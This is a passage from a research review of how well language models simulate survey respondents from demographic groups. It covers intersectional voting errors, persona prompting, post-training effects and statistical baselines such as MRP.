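3. Recalculate the worst-group error.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and find the share of shuffles with an error at least as large as the real one. That share is p.

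A small p means that random splitting rarely produces an error this large. At the usual 5% threshold, the rise in error was larger than chance would explain for Claude in 2012 and 2016 and for Llama in 2016. In the other three cases, small samples alone could explain it.

For 2020, Claude gave Native American respondents a net 12 more Democratic votes than they reported, six among the 42 women and six among the 47 men. No other division of those 12 votes gives a lower worst-group error, so every shuffle produced an error at least as large, which is why p is 1.00. The result therefore provides no evidence about larger groups such as Hispanic men.

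The test also understates the evidence when the worst group is large. Claude's worst group in 2012 was white men. Its estimate for them was 13.9 points too Republican, compared with 5.1 points for white voters as a whole. The sample included 1,205 white men, and a random half of the white respondents would almost never differ that much from the rest. The p-value is as high as 0.010 only because shuffled groups of 30 or 40 people occasionally reach 14 points by chance.

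What remains after the test is a real error about gender within racial groups, which is not necessarily an error about the combination. Shuffling removes the model's general mistake about men along with anything specific to Hispanic men. A rough way to separate the two is to add the race and gender errors and subtract the overall error, which both include. For Llama's Hispanic men in 2016, this predicts:

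−12.7 − 13.7 + 4.7 = −21.7 points

The actual error was −21.2, so the general mistakes about Hispanic voters and about men are enough to explain it.

Less-educated Hispanic voters are a better candidate for an intersectional error. Llama's estimate for the 208 Hispanic voters with a high school education or less was 21.6 points too Republican in 2012, whereas the same sum predicts an error of about 12 points. Its average error for the other 316 Hispanic voters was about 1 point. An audit by race alone would have found a 9-point error for Hispanic voters but missed that nearly all of it came from the less-educated group.

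The researchers did not run the shuffle test for education, and they do not claim that their intersectional results go beyond small-sample noise. But a random 208 of those 524 people would hardly ever differ from the whole group by 12 points. Among combinations of race and education, this subgroup also had the worst estimates from Claude in 2016 and from both models in 2020. This may be because the models apply the voting pattern of less-educated white Americans to Hispanic Americans.

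### Changing the profile or the instructions

When a prompt stated only one trait, Claude gave the same answer all 20 times for every group. Giving the full profile weakened these stereotypes but did not remove the one about gender. Leaving gender out reduced the largest gender error by 42% for Claude and 22% for Llama, and leaving education out reduced Claude's largest education error by 64%. These omissions did not significantly reduce accuracy for individuals.

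Removing race from the prompts, however, raised the average error across racial groups by about 40% in both models. Claude's estimate for Black voters went from nearly correct to 18.5 points too Republican. A government that removed race from its prompts to avoid bias would have made its estimates for Black voters much less accurate.

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras also compared a plain prompt with two others. One added an instruction not to under-represent the preferences of the voter's racial community, and the other put that instruction in a separate block from the reasoning about the individual. The simple instruction raised Claude's worst racial error from 0.051 to 0.140 in 2012 and from 0.124 to 0.258 in 2020. The separate block did less harm but did not reliably help. It reduced some of Llama's errors in 2012 and 2016, mainly by making its predictions for all groups more Democratic when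 they had been too Republican overall. Changing Llama's internal activity directly also moved its predictions for nearly everyone toward the Democrat, and increased the overall error from 1.4 to 6.6 points.

### Party stereotypes and Black Republicans

These profiles omitted party. The earlier finding that models lean heavily on partisan stereotypes comes from *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026), an unfinished working paper. It uses 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, which had more than 17,000 respondents. The researchers fitted the same regression to the real and simulated answers, and party carried far too much weight in the simulated answers on every issue.

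Every model was also less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. GPT-5 mini's median error was 19 points for Republicans and 11 for Democrats, and Grok 4.1 Fast's was 30 for Republicans and 12 for Democrats.

The paper concludes that accuracy falls substantially for uncommon groups such as Black Republicans. Its figures for combined groups give this claim mixed support, and they come only from GPT-3.5, a very old model.

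| Average error over 30 questions | White respondents | Black respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.165 | 0.208 |
| Independents | 0.165 | 0.189 |
| Republicans | 0.290 | 0.269 |

The error for Black Republicans was large, but slightly smaller than the error for white Republicans, who are a common group. However, the model matched the majority view of Black Republicans on only half of the questions, compared with 83% for white Republicans. Black Republicans may have been more evenly divided, in which case a smaller error would be enough for the model to get the majority view wrong. Their average error also includes more sampling noise, because the survey included 121 Black Republicans and 4,156 white Republicans.

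Shor and colleagues then rearranged the traits in the prompt 100 times for the same 200 people. Simulated support for one abortion restriction ranged from 21% to 41% depending on the order. That was the most extreme result; the standard deviation between orders was 1.3 to 4 points, depending on the question. An analyst who uses one fixed order will usually get only a small error from the ordering, but cannot know whether that order is one that produces a large error.

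### The 2026 midterms

Models may have read about the elections of 2012 to 2020 during training, including published figures for how each group voted. A forecast made before an election avoids this problem. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns created 1,000 personas for each of 14 states and obtained vote probabilities from GPT-6-sol five weeks before the vote. The simulation's typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. The simulation correctly predicted 9 of the 14 winners, and the polls 10.

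Both methods leaned too Republican, the simulation by an average of 5.7 points and the polls by 3.8. Removing each method's average lean leaves errors of about 6.0 points for the simulation (√(8.3² − 5.7²)) and 5.1 for the polls (√(6.4² − 3.8²)). With only 14 races, that gap is too small to show which method better estimates differences between states.

In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave their personas biographies, memories of events and, in some cases, news to read. They estimated a Democratic lead of 18.7 points in the national House vote, when the polling average was 8.7. Their simulation was to the left of the polls, while the Senate simulation was to the right of the actual results, so shifting both in the same direction would not correct them.

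An official result can check a simulated total but not a simulated subgroup:

Overall Democratic share = Σ (group's share of voters × group's Democratic share)

Officials publish vote totals, but because ballots are secret, nobody records how each group voted, and many different sets of group figures could produce the same total. Researchers therefore have to check subgroup estimates against surveys, which have sampling error. Verasight compared its simulated differences between groups with those in the CNN Voter Poll. The simulated differences were mostly in the right direction, with a correlation of 0.79, but they were too small. The largest errors were for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

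### Ratings of the same text by different groups

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open-weight models on rating how offensive Reddit comments are, how polite workplace emails are and how intimate tweets are. The data included 43,402 ratings from 971 people, about six per text. The researchers gave the models each text with no profile, with one trait, or with two traits chosen from gender, age, race and education. They left out Hispanic raters because the data included too few of them.

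Each rating has five steps, so the measure takes account of how far off a model is:

Similarity = 1 − (average number of steps the ratings must move ÷ 4)

When everyone in a group chooses "not offensive at all", the similarity is 0.75 if the model puts everyone one step higher and 0 if it puts everyone at "very offensive". The effect of a profile is the similarity with the profile minus the similarity without it, both measured against the same group.

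When given no profile, the models came closest to the ratings of white and college-educated people. The race result is firmer than the education result. Every instruction-tuned model (one further trained to follow instructions) still matched white raters more closely than Black raters when the researchers kept only one rating per group for each text, so that no group had more ratings than another. The education result depended on the task. On offensiveness, 9 of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to people with a high school education or less.

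Adding a profile barely changed how closely these 12 models matched human raters on average, but it improved the match for some groups and worsened it for others. Telling a model to answer as a Black rater lowered its similarity to Black raters by 0.033 across the three tasks and by 0.074 on offensiveness. The largest drop was 0.087, for Black women on offensiveness. The next table shows the ratings behind that drop, on a scale from 0 to 1.

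| Raters, on offensiveness | Real difference from the average rater | Change when the profile was added |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Black women | +0.061 | +0.104 |
| Black men | +0.061 | +0.063 |
| White women | −0.019 | +0.005 |
| White men | −0.008 | −0.025 |

Black women and Black men differed from the average rater by the same amount. The models exaggerated the effect of race and added a gender difference that hardly existed among the raters.

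The effects of "Black" and "woman" on the ratings nearly add up. Their separate changes total 0.119, and the combined profile produced a change of 0.104. The gap between women and men was 0.043 when the profile gave only gender and 0.041 when it also included "Black". If the models had usually treated the two identities as one, much of that gap should have disappeared. Occhipinti and colleagues describe the combination as non-additive, but they are referring to similarity scores.

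A model's ratings can become more similar to a group's without the model having captured the group's view. Without a profile, the models rated emails as much less polite than people did (0.38 against 0.58). Adding almost any profile raised the rating and so improved the similarity score, but only 5 of 11 profiles moved the rating in the direction that the group actually differed. On offensiveness, the same rise in ratings moved instruction-tuned models further from the human ratings. Models without instruction tuning improved for every group.

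*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested five open models with every combination of up to nine traits. Agreement with human raters was usually highest with three traits or fewer, and on politeness four of the five models did best with no profile. However, chance favours short profiles in this comparison. With eight traits, the researchers report the best of 28 possible pairs and the best of 56 triples, but there is only one full profile.

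*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence for simulation. The researchers asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic and compared the answers with ratings from at least 50 members of each group. A single model estimate was more accurate than one person's guess about the group, even when that person belonged to it. For women, it was about as accurate as averaging the ratings of three to five women. That is useful to someone who can afford only one rater, but it is a low standard, since the average of four people's answers to an evenly split question is typically off by 25 percentage points. The researchers expect human judgment to remain necessary for intersectional and rare groups.

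### Agreement and conflict with the survey studies

Models tripled the gender gap in voting and produced one in offensiveness ratings where none existed, but they halved it in the climate survey. In both the voting and climate studies, gender had its strongest effect when it was the only trait in the prompt. Claude's gender gap was 18 times the real one with gender alone and 3.6 times with the full profile. The climate personas had nine traits, including party, which may have weakened the effect of gender so much that the models understated the gap.

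The Senate simulation made group differences too small, while the presidential one made several too large. This may be because Verasight used vote probabilities in the Senate simulation, whereas Claude in effect gave each profile a single certain vote in the presidential one.

The conflicting findings on race are harder to reconcile. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that models often ignore race when a prompt also names another trait, and Wang and colleagues found that ethnic differences nearly vanish in long profiles. Yet race kept most of its effect in the two-trait rating profiles, and removing it from a six-trait voter profile made Claude's estimate for Black voters much less accurate. Votes may be a special case because the link between race and party is so well known. Race may also lose its effect only when a prompt includes party, which was missing from both the voter profiles and the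 rating profiles. Adding party to the voter profiles and then removing race again would test this.

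## Evidence on why the errors arise

Most of language models' training text does not record who wrote it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that this makes it hard for a model to represent a demographic group. Later experiments support part of their argument but also show that some errors have other causes.

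### Text about a group and text by its members

The argument has four steps:

1. A woman who writes about immigration seldom mentions that she is a woman, so a model cannot connect her opinion with her gender.
2. When a text does name a group, its author is at least as likely to be an outsider as a member.
3. A persona prompt names the group, so the model draws on what outsiders write about it as well as what members write.
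4. Training rewards a model for predicting the likeliest words, so its answers for a group cluster around the most typical ones.

The researchers tested this with 3,200 people in the United States. Some answered open-ended questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. For example, a white person might answer as a Black person. Four models from 2023 then answered the same questions for 16 identities. With four models and six measures of similarity, there were 24 comparisons per question for each identity.

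On a question about what it is like to belong to a given group, the models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations of members than to members' own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, the same was true in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women, but 15 for white people. GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border" when it answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision.

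An experiment with names gives more direct evidence for the mechanism. A name such as Darnell Pierre often appears online beside text written by the person it belongs to, whereas the label "Black man" usually does not appear beside text written by a Black man. When the prompt used a name instead of a label, the models' answers for Black men and Black women often, though not always, came closer to those of real people in those groups.

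However, models do more than repeat outsiders' beliefs. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), chatbots playing Democrats and Republicans gave more extreme answers about the environment than real partisans did. But the Republican chatbot's answers were much closer to real Republicans' views than Democrats' beliefs about those views were. One would expect this pattern if the training text mixes members' and outsiders' accounts.

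The argument also does not predict the direction of an error. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 and Gemini the same partisan personas and briefing material. GPT-5.1's answers went in the opposite direction from people's on questions about the other party, while Gemini's did so on questions about the persona's own party. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 erred in opposite directions on vaccine safety. Developers use overlapping internet text, so these differences probably come partly from what each company does with it.

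The fourth step, about the likeliest answer, is the weakest. Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy, and a model gives support a probability of q. The usual measure of error in training, called cross-entropy, averages:

Loss = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

If 60% of a group gives one of two answers and a model assigns that answer probability q, the model's expected training loss is lowest at q = 0.6, where it is 0.67. The loss rises to 0.98 at q = 0.9, so training to predict text penalises a model for giving the minority answer too little probability. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that all four models they tested gave less varied answers than people on nearly every measure. But these models had been trained further after learning to predict text, and that later training is a more likely cause than the text prediction itself.

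### Training after the base stage

A *base model* has only learned to predict text. Developers then use *post-training* to make it follow instructions and give the kinds of answers they want. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) measured how post-training affects the variety of a model's answers. The researchers asked models for repeated random draws from a stated distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, and calculated the total variation distance between the draws and the target.

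OLMo-2 is useful for this test because its developers released a version from every stage of training. The distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferred answers and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Not all additional training increases the distance. It was 0.203 for a Qwen2.5 base model and 0.168 for a version trained on trillions more words and word pieces without instructions, but 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version.

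The same loss of variety affects survey answers. Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o 50 times on each combination of persona and question at temperature 1, and for 57% of the combinations it gave the same answer every time. The nearly fixed replies in the climate survey might therefore have persisted at a higher temperature.

Post-training also changes how far apart groups appear. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their tuned versions on 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey. The models answered in free text as individual members of a group, and separately estimated the group's whole distribution of answers. In the table, a group difference of 1 matches the real difference between groups, and errors are total variation distances.

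| Model | Size of group differences, answering as individuals | Error, answering as individuals | Error, stating the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.69 | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 2.24 | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3 7B, base | 0.66 | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Olmo-3 7B, tuned | 2.01 | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3 32B, base | 0.70 | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo-3 32B, tuned | 2.06 | 0.427 | 0.185 |

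The base models made group differences about 30% too small, and the tuned models made them about twice too large. This may help explain why studies of tuned models so often find exaggeration. It does not show that post-training strengthens stereotypes, because nearly unanimous answers can exaggerate group differences by themselves, as explained earlier. The base models were not accurate either. When they answered as individuals, their error was about the same as the 0.271 that would result from giving every option an equal share. The six groups were mostly political, and none were racial or combined more than one identity.

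An older concern is that post-training changes whose opinions a model expresses. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 American groups. Models tuned on human feedback gave answers closer to the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people than base models did. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the base model davinci scored 0.772 for very conservative people and 0.768 for very liberal people. The tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 and 0.711, a worse match for both groups, with a larger drop for conservatives. The two are separate models, not one model before and after tuning. The scores are for answers given without a persona, but adding one improved the match only modestly.

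Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested whether post-training also causes models to ignore race when a prompt names a second trait, using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They gave each base model text formatted as a database of survey records, starting with two completed examples about weather forecasts and commuting, and had it fill in the next record. They then gave the tuned version the same text. For Llama, they also tried the tuned version in its normal chat format.

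The next table gives the results in percentage points. A negative shortfall means the model kept a trait too rarely. The last row gives the smallest change that the test had an 80% chance of detecting.

| | Llama, race | Llama, religion | Mistral, race | Mistral, religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall in the base model | −10.8 | −5.3 | −7.3 | −3.6 |
| Change after tuning | +0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 | +1.9 |
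| Smallest detectable change | 5.9 | 2.7 | 5.8 | 5.3 |

Llama's shortfall for race was as large before post-training as after it, and the chat format made no difference. The 95% interval for the effect of tuning runs from −3.5 to +4.7 points, so post-training could account for at most about a third of the tuned model's shortfall. The evidence on Mistral is weaker, especially for religion, where a change larger than the whole shortfall could have gone undetected.

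Rennard and Xypolopoulos attribute the shortfall to norms in the training text, but the experiment does not establish that. A model that picked one of the two traits at random would also keep race too rarely. The base model may not have learned to avoid race; it may never have learned when race matters. In either case, post-training did not cause the problem in Llama, and removing safety training would probably not solve it.

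The result may not apply to closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which are much larger than Llama and differ in their training text and post-training. Any of these differences could explain GPT-5.5's slightly smaller shortfall for race. Outside researchers cannot run the same comparison on closed models because their developers have not released the base versions.

### Identity inside the model

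If the problem is already present in a base model, either the model lacks information about groups or it has the information and does not use it. Robbani looked for the answer inside Mistral-7B and distinguished three properties:

- Identity is *readable* if a statistical method can recover a group's opinions from the model's internal activity.
- It is *faithfully arranged* if groups with similar real opinions also produce similar internal activity.
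- It is *used* if changing the identity in the prompt changes the answers accordingly.

Earlier research had already shown that demographic identity can be read from a model's internal activity. Robbani tested whether differences in that activity match differences in groups' opinions. For each pair of groups defined by the same two types of trait, such as age and party, Robbani calculated the distance between their real answers, averaged over up to 300 questions, and the distance between the model's internal activity when a prompt described each group. A high correlation between the two sets of distances means that groups with similar answers also tend to produce similar activity in the model.

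Robbani repeated this at 1,089 places in the model. The highest of so many correlations would be high partly by chance, so Robbani chose the best place using some of the data and measured the correlation there on the rest.

The test of use replaced the entire identity in the prompt. If A and B are two groups, the effect is:

Effect = distance from the answer for A to B's real opinion − distance from the answer for B to B's real opinion

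Replacing the whole identity recovered about 0.004 of error on average, less than 2% of the model's total error of about 0.37. On one question, the real answers of people aged 18 to 29 and 50 to 64 differed by 11 points, but the model's answers for these groups differed by only 1.7 points.

This formula measures only net movement toward the new group's real opinion, so movement in a wrong direction can cancel out movement toward it. The figure therefore supports the claim that identity did not make the answers more accurate better than it supports the claim that identity left them unchanged. It also depends on the probabilities of the answer letters, which are an unreliable measure of the model's answers. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos had a base model state the whole distribution of answers, its answers differed more between groups than people's did.

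A second set of questions shows the effect of a swap for each type of group, in both the base model and a tuned version.

| Traits | Correlation with real differences | Effect of a swap, base (% of error) | Effect of a swap, tuned (% of error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
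| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

The model did not make more use of the arrangements that were more faithful. Education and income had one of the most faithful arrangements but the smallest effect in the base model, while race and ideology had a poor arrangement and the largest effect. Robbani also copied internal activity from one group's prompt into another's to see whether the answer would change accordingly. Only the result for race and ideology remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The experiment used 12 pairs of groups per type, so it could have missed modest effects.

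The arrangement of groups inside the model is right on average over hundreds of questions, but not on any particular one. A statistical readout from the best single place in the model gave estimates 21% to 31% closer to the survey than the model's own answers, but it recovered almost none of the order of the groups on individual questions. Its correlations with the real order were between −0.05 and 0.07, when survey noise would have allowed at least 0.81. Averaging other groups' real answers to the same question was more accurate than the readout. These results suggest that the errors are not simply a failure to output accurate estimates the model already contains.

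Combinations with race had the weakest arrangements, and race with religion was the weakest of all. One reason is that the arrangement depended heavily on how the groups were described. At the best place for race and religion, the correlation was 0.16 with one description and 0.45 with another. Also, few parts of the model carried the information. Mistral-7B has 1,024 attention heads, which are small components that move information between words. Only 5% of them had a correlation above 0.3 for race and religion, compared with 84% to 92% for the two best types of combination.

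Labels for education and income also have an advantage because their words have a natural order. The similarity of the words alone correlated at 0.64 with real differences in opinion. After Robbani controlled for this similarity, the model's own correlation at one fixed place fell from 0.67 to 0.35. Labels such as "Black" and "Asian", or "Hindu" and "Mormon", have no such order. Sampling noise cannot explain the weak result for race, because the distances between real groups were almost perfectly reliable. The pattern also appeared in Qwen3-8B and barely changed after that model was trained on ten billion tokens of human behavior. These findings do not explain why models learn a poor arrangement for race.

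### Answers bent towards social approval

People often give interviewers the answer that they think sounds better, and models may have learned to do the same. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tested three tuned models on questions from the 2020 American election survey. For nine questions, they identified the socially approved answer, such as more government spending to help people pay for health insurance. They then calculated a desirability gap, which on most unordered questions is:

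Desirability gap = model's share giving the approved answer − people's share giving it

For questions with ordered answers, the gap was the difference between the average answers, divided by the length of the scale. The average gap was +0.224 for Llama-3.1-8B, +0.187 for GPT-4.1-mini and +0.117 for Llama-3.1-70B, so all three models leaned toward the approved answers.

If the models were avoiding disapproval, changing the prompt might reduce the gap. Chapala and colleagues tried asking what "this respondent" would think, reversing the question, telling the model to value logic, and promising that nobody would judge the answers. The next table shows how the average absolute gap changed for three of these prompts. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% interval excludes zero.

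| Change to the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about "this respondent", with no other edits | −0.064* | +0.029 | −0.043* |
| Telling the model to value logic | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042* |
| Promising not to judge | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065* |

Reversing the question worked for only six questions and increased the gap on average in all three models. Asking about a third person helped two models, but this does not prove that approval-seeking had caused their errors. The wording may instead have turned a role-playing task into a prediction task, and tuned models are usually better at prediction. The promise not to judge tested the approval theory more directly, and it made GPT-4.1-mini's answers worse.

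A general lean to the left would produce the same gap, because people on the left gave the approved answer more often on all nine questions. Two of the questions divided left and right only weakly, which makes them a better test of the approval theory. GPT-4.1-mini's gap was +0.301 on the one about drug addiction, which supports the theory, and −0.048 on the one about gender roles, which does not.

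A pull toward socially approved answers could help explain why models overstated concern about the climate on most questions, since concern is arguably the more approved answer. It cannot easily explain why they understated the concern of very conservative Black men, and it would not make them lose the effect of race in combined personas. Chapala and colleagues did not test base models, so their results do not show whether post-training produces the bias.

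### Memorised survey tables

Memorised survey results could also make a model appear to drop traits. The best evidence against this explanation is that collapse was equally common in the controlled experiments whether or not the model's single-trait estimates were accurate.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos give three further arguments against memorisation as the explanation. The models' single-trait errors were about two to four times the difference between random halves of the same real group, so the models were not copying the tables exactly. Memorisation also would not obviously explain why race and religion have less influence than other traits. Finally, the shortfall for race appeared in a base model given a prompt that looked nothing like OpinionQA.

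The first argument rules out exact copying, but a model could still have memorised the figures approximately. The third is weaker, because a model can recall a fact even when the prompt doesn't resemble the text it learned the fact from. The arguments and the test of accuracy together make memorisation an unlikely cause of collapse. Memorisation may still improve some estimates, in which case models would do worse on a new survey than on an old one.

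### Which causes would shrink as models improve

Errors about single groups are the most likely to shrink as models improve. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked tuned models to state distributions, the average error was 0.285 for Olmo-3 7B, 0.185 for Olmo-3 32B and 0.142 for Claude Opus 4.6. Collapse has not decreased in the same way, since GPT-5.5 dropped traits about as often as GPT-4o-mini.

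The loss of variety comes largely from post-training, so it will probably continue unless developers change how they train models. Researchers can avoid much of it by asking a model for a distribution of answers. The tendency to give socially approved answers may also depend more on developers' choices than on a model's ability. GPT-4.1-mini matched people's answers more closely overall than Llama-3.1-70B, but its average desirability gap was no smaller.

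Missing information about authors will remain a problem as long as models learn mostly from anonymous text. Better models might reduce the problem somewhat by inferring more about authors from names and other clues. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson expect newer models to have the same limitation, except those trained on data that link what people say to who they are. Surveys are one source of such data, but they include few people from the smallest combined groups.

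## Repairs tested against human data

Even when a survey reaches very few people in a combined group, it usually includes plenty with each separate trait. That is often enough for a good estimate without a language model. Suppose 50% of a country supports a policy, along with 60% of renters and 45% of people over 65. Renters are 10 points above the national figure and older people are 5 points below it, so the additive estimate for older renters is:

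60 + 45 − 50 = 55%

Rennard and Xypolopoulos applied this rule to the pairs of traits in the Pew data, using the real figures for each single trait. Across about 336,000 combinations of group and question, the estimates had an average total variation distance of 0.062 from the combined groups' real answers, compared with 0.238 for GPT-4o-mini's own answers. Even a perfect simulator would have scored roughly 0.060 because of sampling noise, so the rule left little room for improvement.

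The 0.062 figure slightly understates the error. White Protestants' answers, for example, also count toward the figures for white respondents and for Protestants, so some of the sampling error in the target is also in the estimate. This matters less for a group such as Black Republicans, who make up a small share of both Black respondents and Republicans.

The same rule did not help when the researchers applied it to GPT-4o-mini's own single-trait estimates. The rule needs accurate inputs, because errors in them carry over into the combined estimate. Suppose a model overstates support by 12 points in the whole population, 15 points among renters and 18 among older people. The additive estimate for older renters is then 21 points too high (15 + 18 − 12).

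The rule therefore requires a real survey that asked the question, but it gives a more precise estimate than a crosstab of the same survey. Take a poll of 1,000 people that includes 105 Black respondents, 300 Republicans and perhaps ten people who are both. An estimate from the ten Black Republicans alone has a standard error of about 16 points, compared with about 6 for the additive estimate if we ignore the overlap between the groups.

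However, the rule leaves out interactions between identities. If the policy capped rents for pensioners, 70% of older renters might support it, but the additive estimate would still be 55%. Real opinions are close to additive on average, but an official can't tell from the rule alone whether a particular question is an exception.

### Multilevel regression and poststratification

*Multilevel regression and poststratification* (MRP) is a more flexible way to estimate opinion in small groups. It has three steps:

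1. Fit a regression that predicts people's answers from their traits, such as age, education and whether they rent.
2. Estimate each small group's opinion by combining its own survey answers with what the regression predicts for people with its traits. The fewer people the group has, the more weight the prediction gets.
3. Average the group estimates, weighting each one by the number of such people in the census.

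A simplified version of the second step is:

Estimate = w × group's own figure + (1 − w) × predicted figure

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of people surveyed in the group, σ² is the variance of their answers, and τ is the typical size of a true interaction. Suppose τ is 3 percentage points, the prediction for older renters is 55%, and 14 of the 20 older renters in the survey (70%) support the policy. Then w is only 0.07, so the estimate is 56%. With 500 older renters and the same 70% support, w would be 0.64 and the estimate about 65%.

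MRP can therefore detect an interaction when there is enough data. With 20 people, it mostly returns the additive estimate, which is usually sensible because a 15-point deviation in such a small sample is often noise. If the interaction is real, the estimate will miss most of it.

The census weights correct for a survey that reached the wrong mix of people. Suppose the estimates are 60% for older renters without a degree and 44% for older renters with one, and a city has 8,000 people in the first group and 2,000 in the second. The weighted figure for both groups together is 57%. Without the weights, a survey that reached equal numbers of each would have given 52%.

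Rennard and Xypolopoulos recommend MRP as the standard that simulated respondents should have to beat. Their finding that real opinions are nearly additive supports MRP's main assumption, but they scored the simpler additive rule, not MRP, on combined groups.

*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) suggests applying census weights to a language model's group estimates. Weighting can correct the mix of groups but not the estimates themselves. *When Synthetic Users Fail* reweighted Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to match the American population, but their distance from the real distribution barely changed, going from 0.0108 to 0.0109 on a scale from 0 to 1.

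### Language models against simple predictors

The same benchmark, from July 2026, compared four language models with statistical methods at predicting individual people's answers. The simplest method that used demographics was a lookup table. For each person, it predicted the most common answer among other respondents with the same combination of traits, or among a broader group if the combination was too rare.

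On ten questions from the General Social Survey, the best language model tied with the lookup table at 58.9% correct. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, got 62.2%. On 16 questions about values asked in 63 countries, the best language model got 27.7% and the lookup table got 38.8%. Giving partial credit for near misses did not put the language models ahead.

The statistical methods had an advantage because they learned from half of the survey's respondents before predicting the answers of the other half, so the comparison applies only to questions that people have already been surveyed on. The comparison also pools everyone's answers, and the benchmark's group results cover one trait at a time, so it does not show how the methods compare for groups defined by several traits.

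### Richer profiles and interviews

A model might predict opinions more accurately if given more information about each person than a list of demographic traits. In the best-known test of this idea, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys and repeated them two weeks later. The 2026 revision used Claude Opus 5.5 to predict each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, after removing questions that overlapped with the interview.

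| Source of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Model with demographics | 60.4% |
| Model with a short self-description | 59.7% |
| Model with other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographics were barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer. Using the interview and survey answers together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic profile's accuracy and people's consistency in their own answers. It also cut the average error in the whole sample's mean answers from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations.

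The results for subgroups were more mixed. With demographics alone, accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups. The combined profile reduced this gap to 5.2 points, which matched the gap in how consistently people in those groups repeated their own answers two weeks apart. The gap between education groups fell from 6.9 to 2.7 points. But the interview alone widened the gap between racial groups by 1.8 points, and the combined profile widened the gap between religious attendance groups from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

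Park and colleagues' main comparisons cover one trait at a time, so they do not show whether interviews reduce the error for combined groups. They also measure how often the model predicts individuals correctly, but the estimate of a group's opinion can be far off even when most individual predictions are right, if most of the wrong ones lean the same way.

Interviews also cannot make a small sample larger. A sample of 1,052 adults probably includes about ten Black Republicans. Even perfect simulations of those ten people would give an estimate with a margin of error of about 31 points. The simulations' main benefit is that a researcher can ask them new questions without going back to the participants, who received $60 each for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments.

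Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found much less benefit from detailed profiles. They built digital twins of 1,784 Americans from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the people on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, with the gap measured as a share of the answer scale.

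| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Twins given full profiles were slightly better at ranking people than twins given only demographics, but no more accurate. The twins' average answers were about as far from the real averages as those of a random sample of eight to ten people would be. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Peng and colleagues examined these traits separately and did not report results for combined groups.

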